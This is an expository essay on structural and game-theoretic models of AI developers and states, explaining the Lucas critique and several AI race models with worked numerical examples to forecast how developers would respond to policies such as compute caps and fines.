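# Structural and game-theoretic models of AI developers and states for predicting policy response

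## Why a forecast of policy response needs a model of goals

Structural and game-theoretic models of AI development are mathematical models in which companies and governments pursue stated goals under stated constraints. Economists and political scientists use them to work out how an AI developer or a state would act under a policy that nobody has tried, such as a limit on the speed of AI research or a ban on selling advanced chips abroad. Most are either race models or trade models. In race models, developers or countries compete to reach powerful AI first, and the competition leads them to spend less on safety. Trade models describe how buyers, sellers and governments respond when one government restricts exports of AI chips. Both take their method from economics, where the main argument for it dates from the 1970s and concerns inflation.

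The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let a federal testing centre hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also asks for legal limits on the speed of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where "pacing" means holding development back so that safety work keeps up. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable at 15%. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year a runaway phase of AI improving AI.

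Suppose a cap of this kind becomes law. Can we predict what developers will do under it from years of records of their budgets, computing use, and release dates?

Larsen and Dean illustrate their scheme with a company that puts 64% of its computing power into capabilities research and 4% into other research. A 15% cap on capabilities research would give that company a strong new motive to report some of it as other research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs look "fairly easy to game", and Larsen and Dean want an independent auditor to check what companies disclose. Records from before the cap contain no evidence of this misreporting, which is a reason to doubt forecasts based on those records alone.

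### Lucas and the Phillips curve

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made the general form of this objection. Forecasters of the time described the economy with an equation of the form

y(next year) = F(y, x, θ, e)

where y is the state of the economy, x is government policy, e is chance, and θ is a set of numbers that the forecaster infers from past data. To judge a new policy, they put the new x into the equation, kept θ as it was, and computed the outcome.

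Lucas objected to keeping θ fixed when policy changes. The numbers in θ summarise decisions that households and firms made with some view of what the government would do next. A change in policy changes that view, which changes the decisions and therefore θ. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", an argument economists call the Lucas critique. He granted that the big forecasting models predicted the next few quarters well, but held that this success was no evidence about their worth for comparing policies.

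The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the pattern in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Lucas offered a model in which this pattern appears even though governments cannot rely on higher inflation to lower unemployment, as many economists thought they could. In the model, each seller sees its own price but not the general price level. A higher price may mean that customers want more of the seller's goods, which is a reason to produce more, or that all prices are rising, which is not. Because the seller cannot tell which is happening, it assumes some of each and produces more whenever prices rise faster than expected.

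In an invented example, each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent, and everyone expects inflation of 2%. Output is then 1% above trend in a year of 4% inflation and half a percent below trend in a year of 1% inflation. A statistician who plots such years finds a clean, stable line. If the government then aims for 4% inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it, so inflation no longer surprises them and output returns to trend, although the line predicts that output will stay 1% higher. In Lucas's model, the slope of the line can also change. If policy makes the general price level more erratic, sellers attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond less to it.

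Another of Lucas's examples is closer to an AI company's situation. Forecasters had estimated how much firms invest when they get a tax credit for buying equipment, and had treated every credit as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to vanish have a reason to buy sooner. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then present for one, Lucas calculated an effect about four and a half times as large as the permanent-credit assumption yields. To forecast the response to the actual credit of 1962, forecasters would have had to work out what firms believed the government's policy was, and Lucas thought the credit's novelty made that difficult or perhaps impossible. A first cap on AI development would be at least as novel. A developer that expects the cap to lapse in a year may stockpile chips and wait, while one that expects it to last has reason to move its money elsewhere.

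As a remedy, Lucas proposed treating policy as a rule that people know about and θ as dependent on that rule, an approach he credited to the economists Frank Knight and John Muth. In practice, the forecaster models people's goals and constraints, holds the goals fixed, changes the rule, and recomputes their choices. Lucas limited the method to changes that people understand in advance, because a forecaster can predict their response only when the forecaster and the people affected have the same policy in mind.

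Economists still dispute how much the critique matters in practice, even for monetary policy, where data are plentiful. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) contrasts two studies on the question. Glenn Rudebusch (2005) found that the critique's importance was modest, while Jesper Lindé (2001) found that the usual test could not detect the problem in samples of realistic length. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an earlier argument that past responses remain a fair guide when a policy shift is so small that the public takes a long time to notice it. That argument would not apply to a cap on AI developers' research, because they would notice it the day it passed.

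### A fine, forecast in two ways

An invented example illustrates the two methods. A developer divides its annual budget between speed (research that makes its systems more capable sooner) and safety. In the past three years its budgets were 100, 200 and 300 million dollars, and it spent 10, 20 and 30 million on safety. Next year's budget is 400 million. The government now announces that any developer whose system causes a serious incident will be fined three times its annual budget, here 1.2 billion dollars. The amount is invented, but the SAFE AI Act would carry civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

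Safety spending was 10% of the budget in every past year, so extending the trend gives a forecast of 40 million for next year. The forecast is the same with or without the fine, because no past year had one and the calculation leaves it out. The trend is a reduced-form relationship, meaning a pattern fitted to past behaviour without a model of the goals behind it. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) describes the usual reduced-form procedure as taking the average of past outcomes at the policy setting in question. Here there are no past outcomes at that setting to average.

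A structural model derives behaviour from the developer's goals, beliefs and constraints, so that one can recompute the behaviour when the policy changes. Its central part is the objective, the quantity that the developer is assumed to maximise. Let that be profit minus expected losses from incidents, and assume the following:

- Each dollar spent on speed brings in one dollar of profit.
- The chance of a serious incident in a year is 0.01 divided by z, where z is the share of the budget that goes to safety. At a share of 10% the chance is 10%, and at 20% it is 5%.
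- An incident costs the developer one year's budget in lost customers and repairs, plus the fine, which is φ times the budget.

For each dollar of budget, the developer's payoff is then

V(z) = (1 − z) − (0.01 / z) × (1 + φ)

The first term is profit from speed and the second is the chance of an incident times its cost. Raising z slightly loses profit at a rate of 1 and saves expected losses at a rate of 0.01 × (1 + φ) / z². The best share is the one at which the two rates are equal:

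z² = 0.01 × (1 + φ), so z = 0.1 × √(1 + φ)

Without a fine, φ is 0 and z is 10%, which matches the record. With the fine, φ is 3, the square root of 4 is 2, and z is 20%. The forecast is 80 million dollars for safety, twice what the trend gives. Trying out a few budgets by hand confirms it (all amounts in millions of dollars):

| Safety spending | Chance of an incident | Payoff without the fine | Payoff with the fine |
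|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 380 − 80 = 300 | 380 − 320 = 60 |
| 40 | 10% | 360 − 40 = 320 | 360 − 160 = 200 |
| 80 | 5% | 320 − 20 = 300 | 320 − 80 = 240 |
| 120 | 3.3% | 280 − 13 = 267 | 280 − 53 = 227 |

The 80 million is a counterfactual, the model's prediction for a policy that nobody has tried. Blundell (2017), in *What Have We Learned from Structural Models?*, distinguishes structural models from reduced-form ones by their ability to make such predictions. These predictions require the three assumptions above, which are not always worth making. If past governments had fined developers at many different rates, a researcher could have plotted safety spending against the fine instead. Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, recommend simpler methods in that situation and reserve the full model for questions that lie outside past variation. Their example is a complex income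 tax introduced for the first time.

Suppose the developer now has a rival just like it, and that speed is worth less to each when the other is more careful, because a slower rival is less of a threat. Say each dollar spent on speed brings in 0.1 divided by the rival's safety share, which is one dollar if the rival is at 10% and fifty cents if it is at 20%. Before the fine, both developers are at 10%, as in the record. After it, a developer whose rival stayed at 10% would go to 20%. The rival's best response to 20% is about 28%, the best response to that is about 34%, and so on until both reach 40%. At that point neither can gain by changing only its own budget, so this is a Nash equilibrium. With competition, the fine quadruples safety spending instead of doubling it. A different assumption about how rivals affect each other would give a different result, which is why so much of the work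 on AI races goes into that assumption.

### Where the numbers come from

The 0.01 in the example came from calibration, which means setting a model's numbers by assumption or to match a few targets. With the cost of an incident assumed to be one budget, 0.01 is the value that reproduces the past safety share of 10%. Estimation would mean collecting records of incidents and losses and using a statistical method to infer the numbers, with a margin of error.

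Identification comes before either. It is the question of whether even ideal data of a given kind could single out one value. Budget records cannot do so here. Another developer might have systems that are four times safer at any given level of spending (0.0025 in place of 0.01) but lose four years' budget in an incident. Without a fine, its best share is the square root of 0.0025 × 4, which is again 10%, so its past budgets would be identical to the first developer's. With the fine, its best share is the square root of 0.0025 × 7, or about 13%, so it would spend 53 million dollars instead of the first developer's 80 million. Incident counts might distinguish the two, since the first has a 10% chance of an incident each year and the second 2.5%, but serious incidents are rare enough that this would take a long time.

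This also happens outside the example. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a race model of three AI companies, assumes that racing companies put 50% of their computing power into research and fits the contest to that figure. The fit determines only the product of two of the contest's parameters.

### What has to hold

For a structural forecast to work, the assumed goal must be correct, learnable from evidence, and unchanged by the policy.

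On the first point, if the developer's board has never maximised anything and just follows a custom of spending a tenth on safety, the fine changes nothing, the trend's forecast of 40 million is correct, and the cleverer method is wrong by half. Galiani and Pantano split this condition into two assumptions: that the researcher has the goal right, and that the decision-maker finds the best way to pursue it. They add that both assumptions have come under growing scrutiny, including from pioneers of the approach.

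The developers with identical budgets show how the second condition fails. Computer scientists who study how to infer goals from choices have found that even perfect records of behaviour often fit several goals.

The third condition makes the structural model itself subject to the Lucas critique. Suppose the fine comes with a public investigation, and customers who used to forgive an incident now leave. The developer's own loss rises from one year's budget to two, and the best safety share becomes the square root of 0.01 × 5, about 22%, or 89 million dollars. The model gave 80 million because it held the developer's own loss fixed even though the policy raised it. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) states formally that a model learned under one policy rule predicts correctly under another provided that its "deep" parameters, meaning preferences and technology, do not change with the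 rule. Vansteenberghe explains that nobody can establish from data gathered under a single policy whether a parameter is policy-invariant, that is, unchanged when the policy changes. Researchers can at most check that it stayed the same through past changes, and its stability through future ones remains a conjecture. When Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer ran this check on American monetary policy in 2003, some models with forward-looking households and firms, which were meant to answer Lucas, turned out less stable than the older kind. AI developers have lived under few binding rules, so there is little data for such a check.

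Lucas's remedy is open to his own objection, a problem Grossman takes up in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. The forecaster fits the model assuming that people expected the old policy to continue, then uses it to recommend a new one. But if such recommendations ever influence policy, alert people would have seen the change coming. Grossman responds by modelling the policymaker's choices as well. In the example, the developer may have been spending 10% on safety partly because it already expected a fine. In that case, 10% is not what it would have spent if it had expected no fine, and the numbers chosen to match it were wrong from the start.

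## Race models in which each developer chooses safety once

In the example of the fine, one developer's choice changed another's best choice. Race models differ mostly in their assumptions about this effect. In the simplest models, each developer chooses between speed and safety only once, at the start of the race.

### Skimping on safety to finish first

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

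A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team therefore maximises

(chance of winning) × s + (chance of losing) × (1 − e) × (the winner's safety level)

The number µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if capabilities range up to µ = 10 but usually does if they range up to only µ = 0.1.

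Take two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose both teams are at safety level s, and one considers lowering its level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es, so the gain is es × ε/µ. But the team already wins half the time, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/2. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

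es/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1

With e = 1 and µ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With µ = 2, both choose complete safety.

The same calculation shows why extra teams are dangerous. With n teams, the gain from lowering safety is still es × ε/µ, but the expected loss falls to ε/n, because a team suffers from its own poor safety only when it wins. The equilibrium safety level is then µ/(en). Enmity raises the gain from lowering safety because it makes losing to a successful rival worse.

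If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, weaker teams choose less safety. A weak team will probably lose, so it gives up little by cutting corners, while a strong team will probably win and face the risks of its own AI. With two teams, the equilibrium safety level is x/(1 + e), where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 20% safety and one with 1.6 chooses 80%. The more capable team still always wins.

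If the teams have full information, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and on the level of enmity, e. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of success. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, again up to 1. Close races are therefore more dangerous, and adding teams makes them more likely. The average lead among n teams is µ/(n + 1), which at µ = 2 is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

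The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information can each raise the risk in this model, but only more enmity always does. When capability matters little (µ = 0.5) and enmity is 0.5, more information lowers the risk for two teams, from 78% if each knows only its own capability to 67% if they also know each other's. When capability matters much more (µ = 6), enmity is still 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Each of the five is more reckless at any given capability,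 but it is weak teams that take the risks, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

Public information is dangerous at high µ for a similar reason. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. If they know every team's capability, the winner is reckless whenever the top two are close.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should merge, build trust and share discoveries. They also note that keeping capabilities secret, which is sometimes better in their model, could make trust harder to build.

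### Luck, and accidents by the loser

In that model the highest score wins with certainty. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each developer is equally likely to win. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the developer with the higher score always wins, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues studied.

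Suppose two equally capable states know each other's capability, and enmity is 1. A small cut ε in safety now raises a state's chance of winning by ε × m/4, for a gain of s × ε × m/4. The loss is still ε/2, so both states choose a safety level of s = 2/m. They choose 20% safety when decisiveness (m) is 10, 50% when it is 4, and complete safety when it is 2 or below. In the model with no luck, the same two states would take no precautions.

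This changes the prediction about information. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. As luck matters more, closely matched states that know they are closely matched raise their safety quickly, because cutting corners no longer gives them much advantage. States that know only their own capability do so more slowly. As in the earlier model, having no knowledge of capabilities is never worse than knowing only one's own.

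Whether a law requiring AI developers to publish their capabilities would raise or lower the risk depends on m, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues say m is hard to quantify and suggest judging it by how certain the participants sound. For instance, American and British estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed became much more precise between 1939 and 1942, which they take as a sign of rising decisiveness.

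They also offer historical cases, which I would not lean on if I were a forecaster, to put it bluntly.

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles fast. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a case in which private information made a supposed laggard reckless. By 1961, however, Washington had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40, and the United States had still built more than 1,000 by 1965, although the model predicts that a race with a large, known gap should calm down. The cases are also mostly about how fast states built weapons, which is only loosely related to how safely they built them.

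Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety level affect the risk of disaster, whereas Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's. They include the loser because real races involve many risky tests along the way. The two ignorant teams with µ = 2 and an enmity of 1 chose complete safety when only the winner's level counted, but each chooses 50% if winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety. Half of the winner's safety then depends on the other team's precautions, so each team has less reason to take its own.

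### The price of computing power

Capability in both models is a gift of nature. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy it. Each developer buys computing power at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its objective is the expected prize, minus the expected cost of a disaster, minus the bill for computing power. The odds of a safe outcome depend on both purchases:

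odds of safety = A × (safety computing)^α / performance^θ, where performance = B × (performance computing)^β

A and B are productivities, and α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The most important parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. It can be negative, as when customers refuse to buy a self-driving car unless it is safe.

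Suppose the government taxes computing power, and identical developers respond by halving both purchases. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, the odds of safety rise by 41%, because the systems become less capable and therefore easier to secure. With θ at 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the loss of safety research matters more. Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. They checked this and their other results numerically at many settings but did not prove them in general.

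Subsidizing one developer has less consistent effects. If θ is high, a moderate subsidy does less harm when it goes to the more productive developer, because it widens the lead and reduces the pressure to cut corners on safety. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding about close races. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the weaker one, who would otherwise neglect safety to keep up.

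A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to put its resources into safety. This result holds only if the prize has a fixed size. A developer that values better or earlier AI for its own sake would still put some resources into performance, even without rivals.

Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire. When developers differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, Jensen and colleagues often find it safer to subsidise the one with less to lose. That developer is more easily tempted to cut corners when it falls behind, while its more cautious rival avoids doing so anyway.

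### Are more rivals always worse?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the number of competitors. Each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe for everyone, and only the loosest developer's choice matters for that. The pressure on a developer to loosen its restrictions is proportional to

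(N − 1) × π / (N × (N + π))

where N is the number of developers and π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth half as much as a catastrophe costs, this is 0.10 with two developers, 0.07 with five and 0.04 with ten. Two is the worst number whenever π is below 1. If winning is worth ten times the loss, the pressure rises from 0.42 with two developers to 0.53 with five.

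The disagreement comes from different assumptions about when a developer's recklessness harms it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team suffers from its own corner-cutting only if it wins, so each extra rival reduces the harm it expects from cutting corners. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the rest endangers itself whether it wins or loses, and the extra strength is less likely to decide the contest when there are many rivals.

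Polborn's model also has more than one equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium for every developer to impose the fewest possible restrictions, because when all the others do so, no single developer can make the world safer by imposing more. A forecaster who knew every developer's goals exactly would still have to guess which equilibrium they would settle on.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add a reason why rivals might slow each other down. Firms may wait for a competitor to deploy first if they can learn from its experience, so competition can produce too little entry as well as a race to the bottom.

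### Racing toward an outcome that firms expect to be bad

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), having more firms does make the race riskier. The firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put a larger share into speed.

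In the model, firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative when the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that firms do this because the others are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out just as hard, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk of doom once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical size, and raise it if the number is above.

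An invented race shows one way in which this reversal can happen. The chance of doom equals the share of its resources that the winning firm spent on speed. Success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and doom costs every firm 1. Firms discount the future at 5% a year. With scarce resources, a firm that spent everything on speed would need 20 years on average to reach AGI, and with ample resources it would need two. If u is the share that each firm spends on speed, and ρ is 1 when resources are scarce and 0.1 when they are ample, the equilibrium is the positive solution of

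(3n − 1)u² + (4ρ − n + 1)u − ρ = 0

| Firms | Chance of doom, scarce resources | Chance of doom, ample resources | Each firm's expected payoff, ample resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | −0.13 |
| 10 | 29% | 31% | −0.23 |

The critical size here is three firms. Spending on safety makes AGI less dangerous but also delays it. With one or two firms, AGI is good for them on average, so delay hurts them. Ample resources shorten the wait, so delay hurts less and the firms spend a larger share on safety. With five firms, AGI is bad for them on average, so they benefit from delay. But when resources are ample, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so safety spending delays it only a little and the firms spend less on it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may get their reversal from a different mechanism, but this example produces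 one by assuming only that the firms are impatient and share a fear of doom.

It also shows why firms stay in a race with a negative expected payoff. With ample resources, each of the five firms expects a payoff of −0.13. A firm that dropped out while the other four carried on as before would expect −0.26, because it would still face the risk of doom but have no chance of the prize.

### What the model implies for policy

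Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that four kinds of policy can help in some circumstances. They predict that consolidation into fewer, larger firms lowers the risk by moving resources from speed to safety, assuming that the industry's total resources stay fixed. If a merged firm attracted much more investment than the separate firms had, AGI would arrive sooner, and whether it would also be safer would depend on the critical size.

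Limits on resources, such as computing power, reduce the risk of doom when the industry is above the critical size and increase it when the industry is below. A government would therefore need to know whether AGI is worth having for the firms building it. Firms race in either case, so the government could not learn this from seeing them race. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the rest, which makes sense if the first step brings the industry below the critical size.

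A firm may also gain by committing itself to go slower. In the invented race with two firms and ample resources, if one firm binds itself to spend 15% on speed instead of 21%, the other drops to just under 20%, and both are better off. This works only if the promise is binding and the rival believes it, because the first firm would now profit from speeding up again. It also requires rivals to slow down in response. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is less encouraging on this point. When one of three labs slows down, the others slow down only part of the way, and under some assumptions about the prize they need not slow down at all.

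The fourth policy is a publicly funded AGI project that puts safety first. Private firms should respond to a careful competitor by being more careful. However, the project is also one more competitor, so it improves safety only if its caution outweighs the added competition. The prediction assumes that the government prefers safety to winning, which is doubtful if it sees itself in a race with another country.

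### Why a selfish firm might ask for regulation

AI companies have warned of catastrophe and asked for rules while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita offers an explanation other than hypocrisy or concern for the public in the article by the Harris School of Public Policy: firms "may support regulation because common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety".

The five firms in the invented race care only about themselves. If a law limited each firm's speed to 10%, the chance of doom would fall from 28% to 10% and each firm's expected payoff would rise from −0.13 to 0.07, so all five should support the law. But a firm that slowed to 10% alone would have an expected payoff of −0.17, because its rivals would slow only from 28% to 27%. Such a firm can therefore consistently ask for a limit while still racing at 28%.

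Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A developer could write this whether it wanted to protect the public or only to survive and win. The difference matters to a forecaster because a selfish developer would exploit any gap in the rules that its rivals could also exploit, while a public-spirited one might not. Restraint that rivals cannot observe would be better evidence of public spirit than such a statement, because it cannot induce them to slow down.

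### One policy in four models

Suppose a government makes computing power scarcer for every developer. The natural way to represent this in Armstrong and colleagues' model is to lower everyone's capability. If capabilities halve, µ falls from 2 to 1, and the risk for two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1 rises from 42% to 67%, because cutting corners now matters more relative to skill. The other models give different answers, and in three of the four the direction of the effect depends on a number that nobody has measured for AI.

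| Model | What each developer or state maximises | What the model omits | Effect of scarcer computing power on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Chance of a safe win, plus partial credit for a rival's safe win | Luck, budgets, accidents by losers | Rises, if capabilities move closer together |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same, with luck in who wins | Budgets, the choice to enter or to disclose | Rises if the race is decisive, little or no change if luck dominates |
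| Jensen and colleagues | Expected prize, minus disaster costs and the computing bill | Entry and exit, inputs other than computing power | Falls if θ is above α/β, otherwise rises |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Expected gain from reaching AGI first, minus the firm's own loss from doom | Firms' concern for anyone else | Falls above the critical number of firms, rises below it |

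## Race models that unfold over time, and how numbers are put into them

In the models so far, each developer makes one choice and cannot react to the others. Real developers watch one another for years. One that slows down can speed up again a month later, and its willingness to slow down depends on how it expects rivals to respond. Two models from autumn 2026 include change over time. In one, two firms can change speed at any moment, and restraint can sometimes sustain itself. In the other, each lab still makes one choice, but the model traces the consequences month by month and puts numbers on them.

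### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. The paper starts from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slower progress in AI capabilities.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, and the firms cannot influence it. A disaster can strike only when the leading firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Disasters strike at a rate λ, called the hazard, which may grow with the distance above the threshold.

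A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability A′, earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βA′)

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm maximizes the sum of its future profits, discounted at rate r and weighted by the chance that no disaster has happened yet. This sum leaves out harm to anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted such harm would pace more readily.

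### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and the two firms are tied exactly at the threshold. They can both race, or they can both pace by moving at the threshold's speed, g. Pacing carries no risk.

A stream of profit that starts at 1 a year, grows at rate a and faces a hazard λ is worth 1 / (r + λ − a). If both firms race, profit grows at α − β. If both pace, it grows at g(α − β) and there is no hazard. For each firm, then:

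- joint racing is worth 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))
- joint pacing is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much if its denominator is no larger than the other, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that the firms give up by pacing. The discount rate cancels out.

In an invented example, α is 60% a year, β is 40%, the discount rate is 25% and g is one half. Racing firms' profits then grow at 20% a year and pacing firms' at 10%, so joint pacing is worth more than joint racing if the hazard is above 10% a year. Joint pacing is worth about 6.7 times a firm's current annual profit (1 / 0.15). Joint racing is worth 10 times that profit at a hazard of 5%, but only 4 times at 20%.

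### Whether the firms would pace without a contract

That comparison shows which outcome two firms would pick if they could sign a binding contract. Without a contract, pacing lasts only if neither firm gains by breaking away, and racing lasts only if neither gains by easing off. Fudenberg and Koh use two cut-offs to determine when these conditions hold.

Most of the strategies considered depend only on where the two firms and the threshold currently stand. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race up to the threshold and then move along with it. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader either waits or keeps going, whichever gives it the higher payoff.

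Pacing can last if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). This is the same formula as in the comparison of values, because a firm can always secure at least the value of joint racing by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival cannot go faster than full speed, so racing alone is no more dangerous than racing together and at least as profitable. Each firm will therefore break away if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing.

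Racing can last if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α, which is 30% a year in the example. Consider a firm with a small lead, exactly on the threshold, whose rival will race whatever happens. If the firm moves with the threshold for a month, it loses half a month of progress and 2.5% of all its later profit. It also avoids one month of hazard, which is 1.7% if the annual hazard is 20% and 3.3% if it is 40%. A month's restraint is therefore worthwhile only at the 40% hazard. The cut-off contains α instead of α − β because the rival does not slow down in return.

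| Hazard above the threshold | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 20% a year | 4.0 | 6.7 | Either |
| 40% a year | 2.2 | 6.7 | Pacing, but not the strategy of always racing |

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh keep the same form for the cut-offs but replace λ with an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

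The middle row is hard to forecast because, as in Polborn's model, the firms' goals alone do not settle the outcome. Both firms would be two-thirds better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if it expects the other to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for its rival and then has to resume racing ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had never waited. Firms in this position might need only a reason to change their expectations, since pacing would then hold without penalties. Each firm's threat to race forever once the other stops pacing is enough to support it.

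Starting late makes pacing harder. Tied firms that are already above the threshold must pause until the threshold catches up with them, and they face the hazard while they wait. With the example's numbers and a hazard of 20%, they will pause if the wait is about two years or less, and keep racing if it is longer.

### What shifts the firms toward pacing

Faster safety progress favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cut-offs fall from 10% and 30% to 4% and 12%, and a hazard of 20% moves from the middle region to the one where always racing cannot last. But if the hazard starts at zero on the threshold and rises steadily above it, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. Patience also matters in that case, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers late in the race.

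A higher hazard also favours pacing, so a technique that makes systems less dangerous can increase the chance of a disaster. Suppose the hazard is 12% and the firms are pacing, which means they face no danger. A new technique then makes systems above the threshold less dangerous, and the hazard falls to 8%. The firms stop pacing and start racing, and after ten years of racing the chance of a disaster is 55%.

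The effect of fiercer competition is harder to predict. If β rises from 40% to 55%, so that most of what one firm gains comes from the other, the lower cut-off drops to 2.5% but the upper one stays at 30%. Firms then have more to gain from pacing together, but they may still fail to do so over a wider range of hazards. Researchers could not locate the upper cut-off from records of a tied race, because the firms' profits grow at α − β and the cut-off depends only on α.

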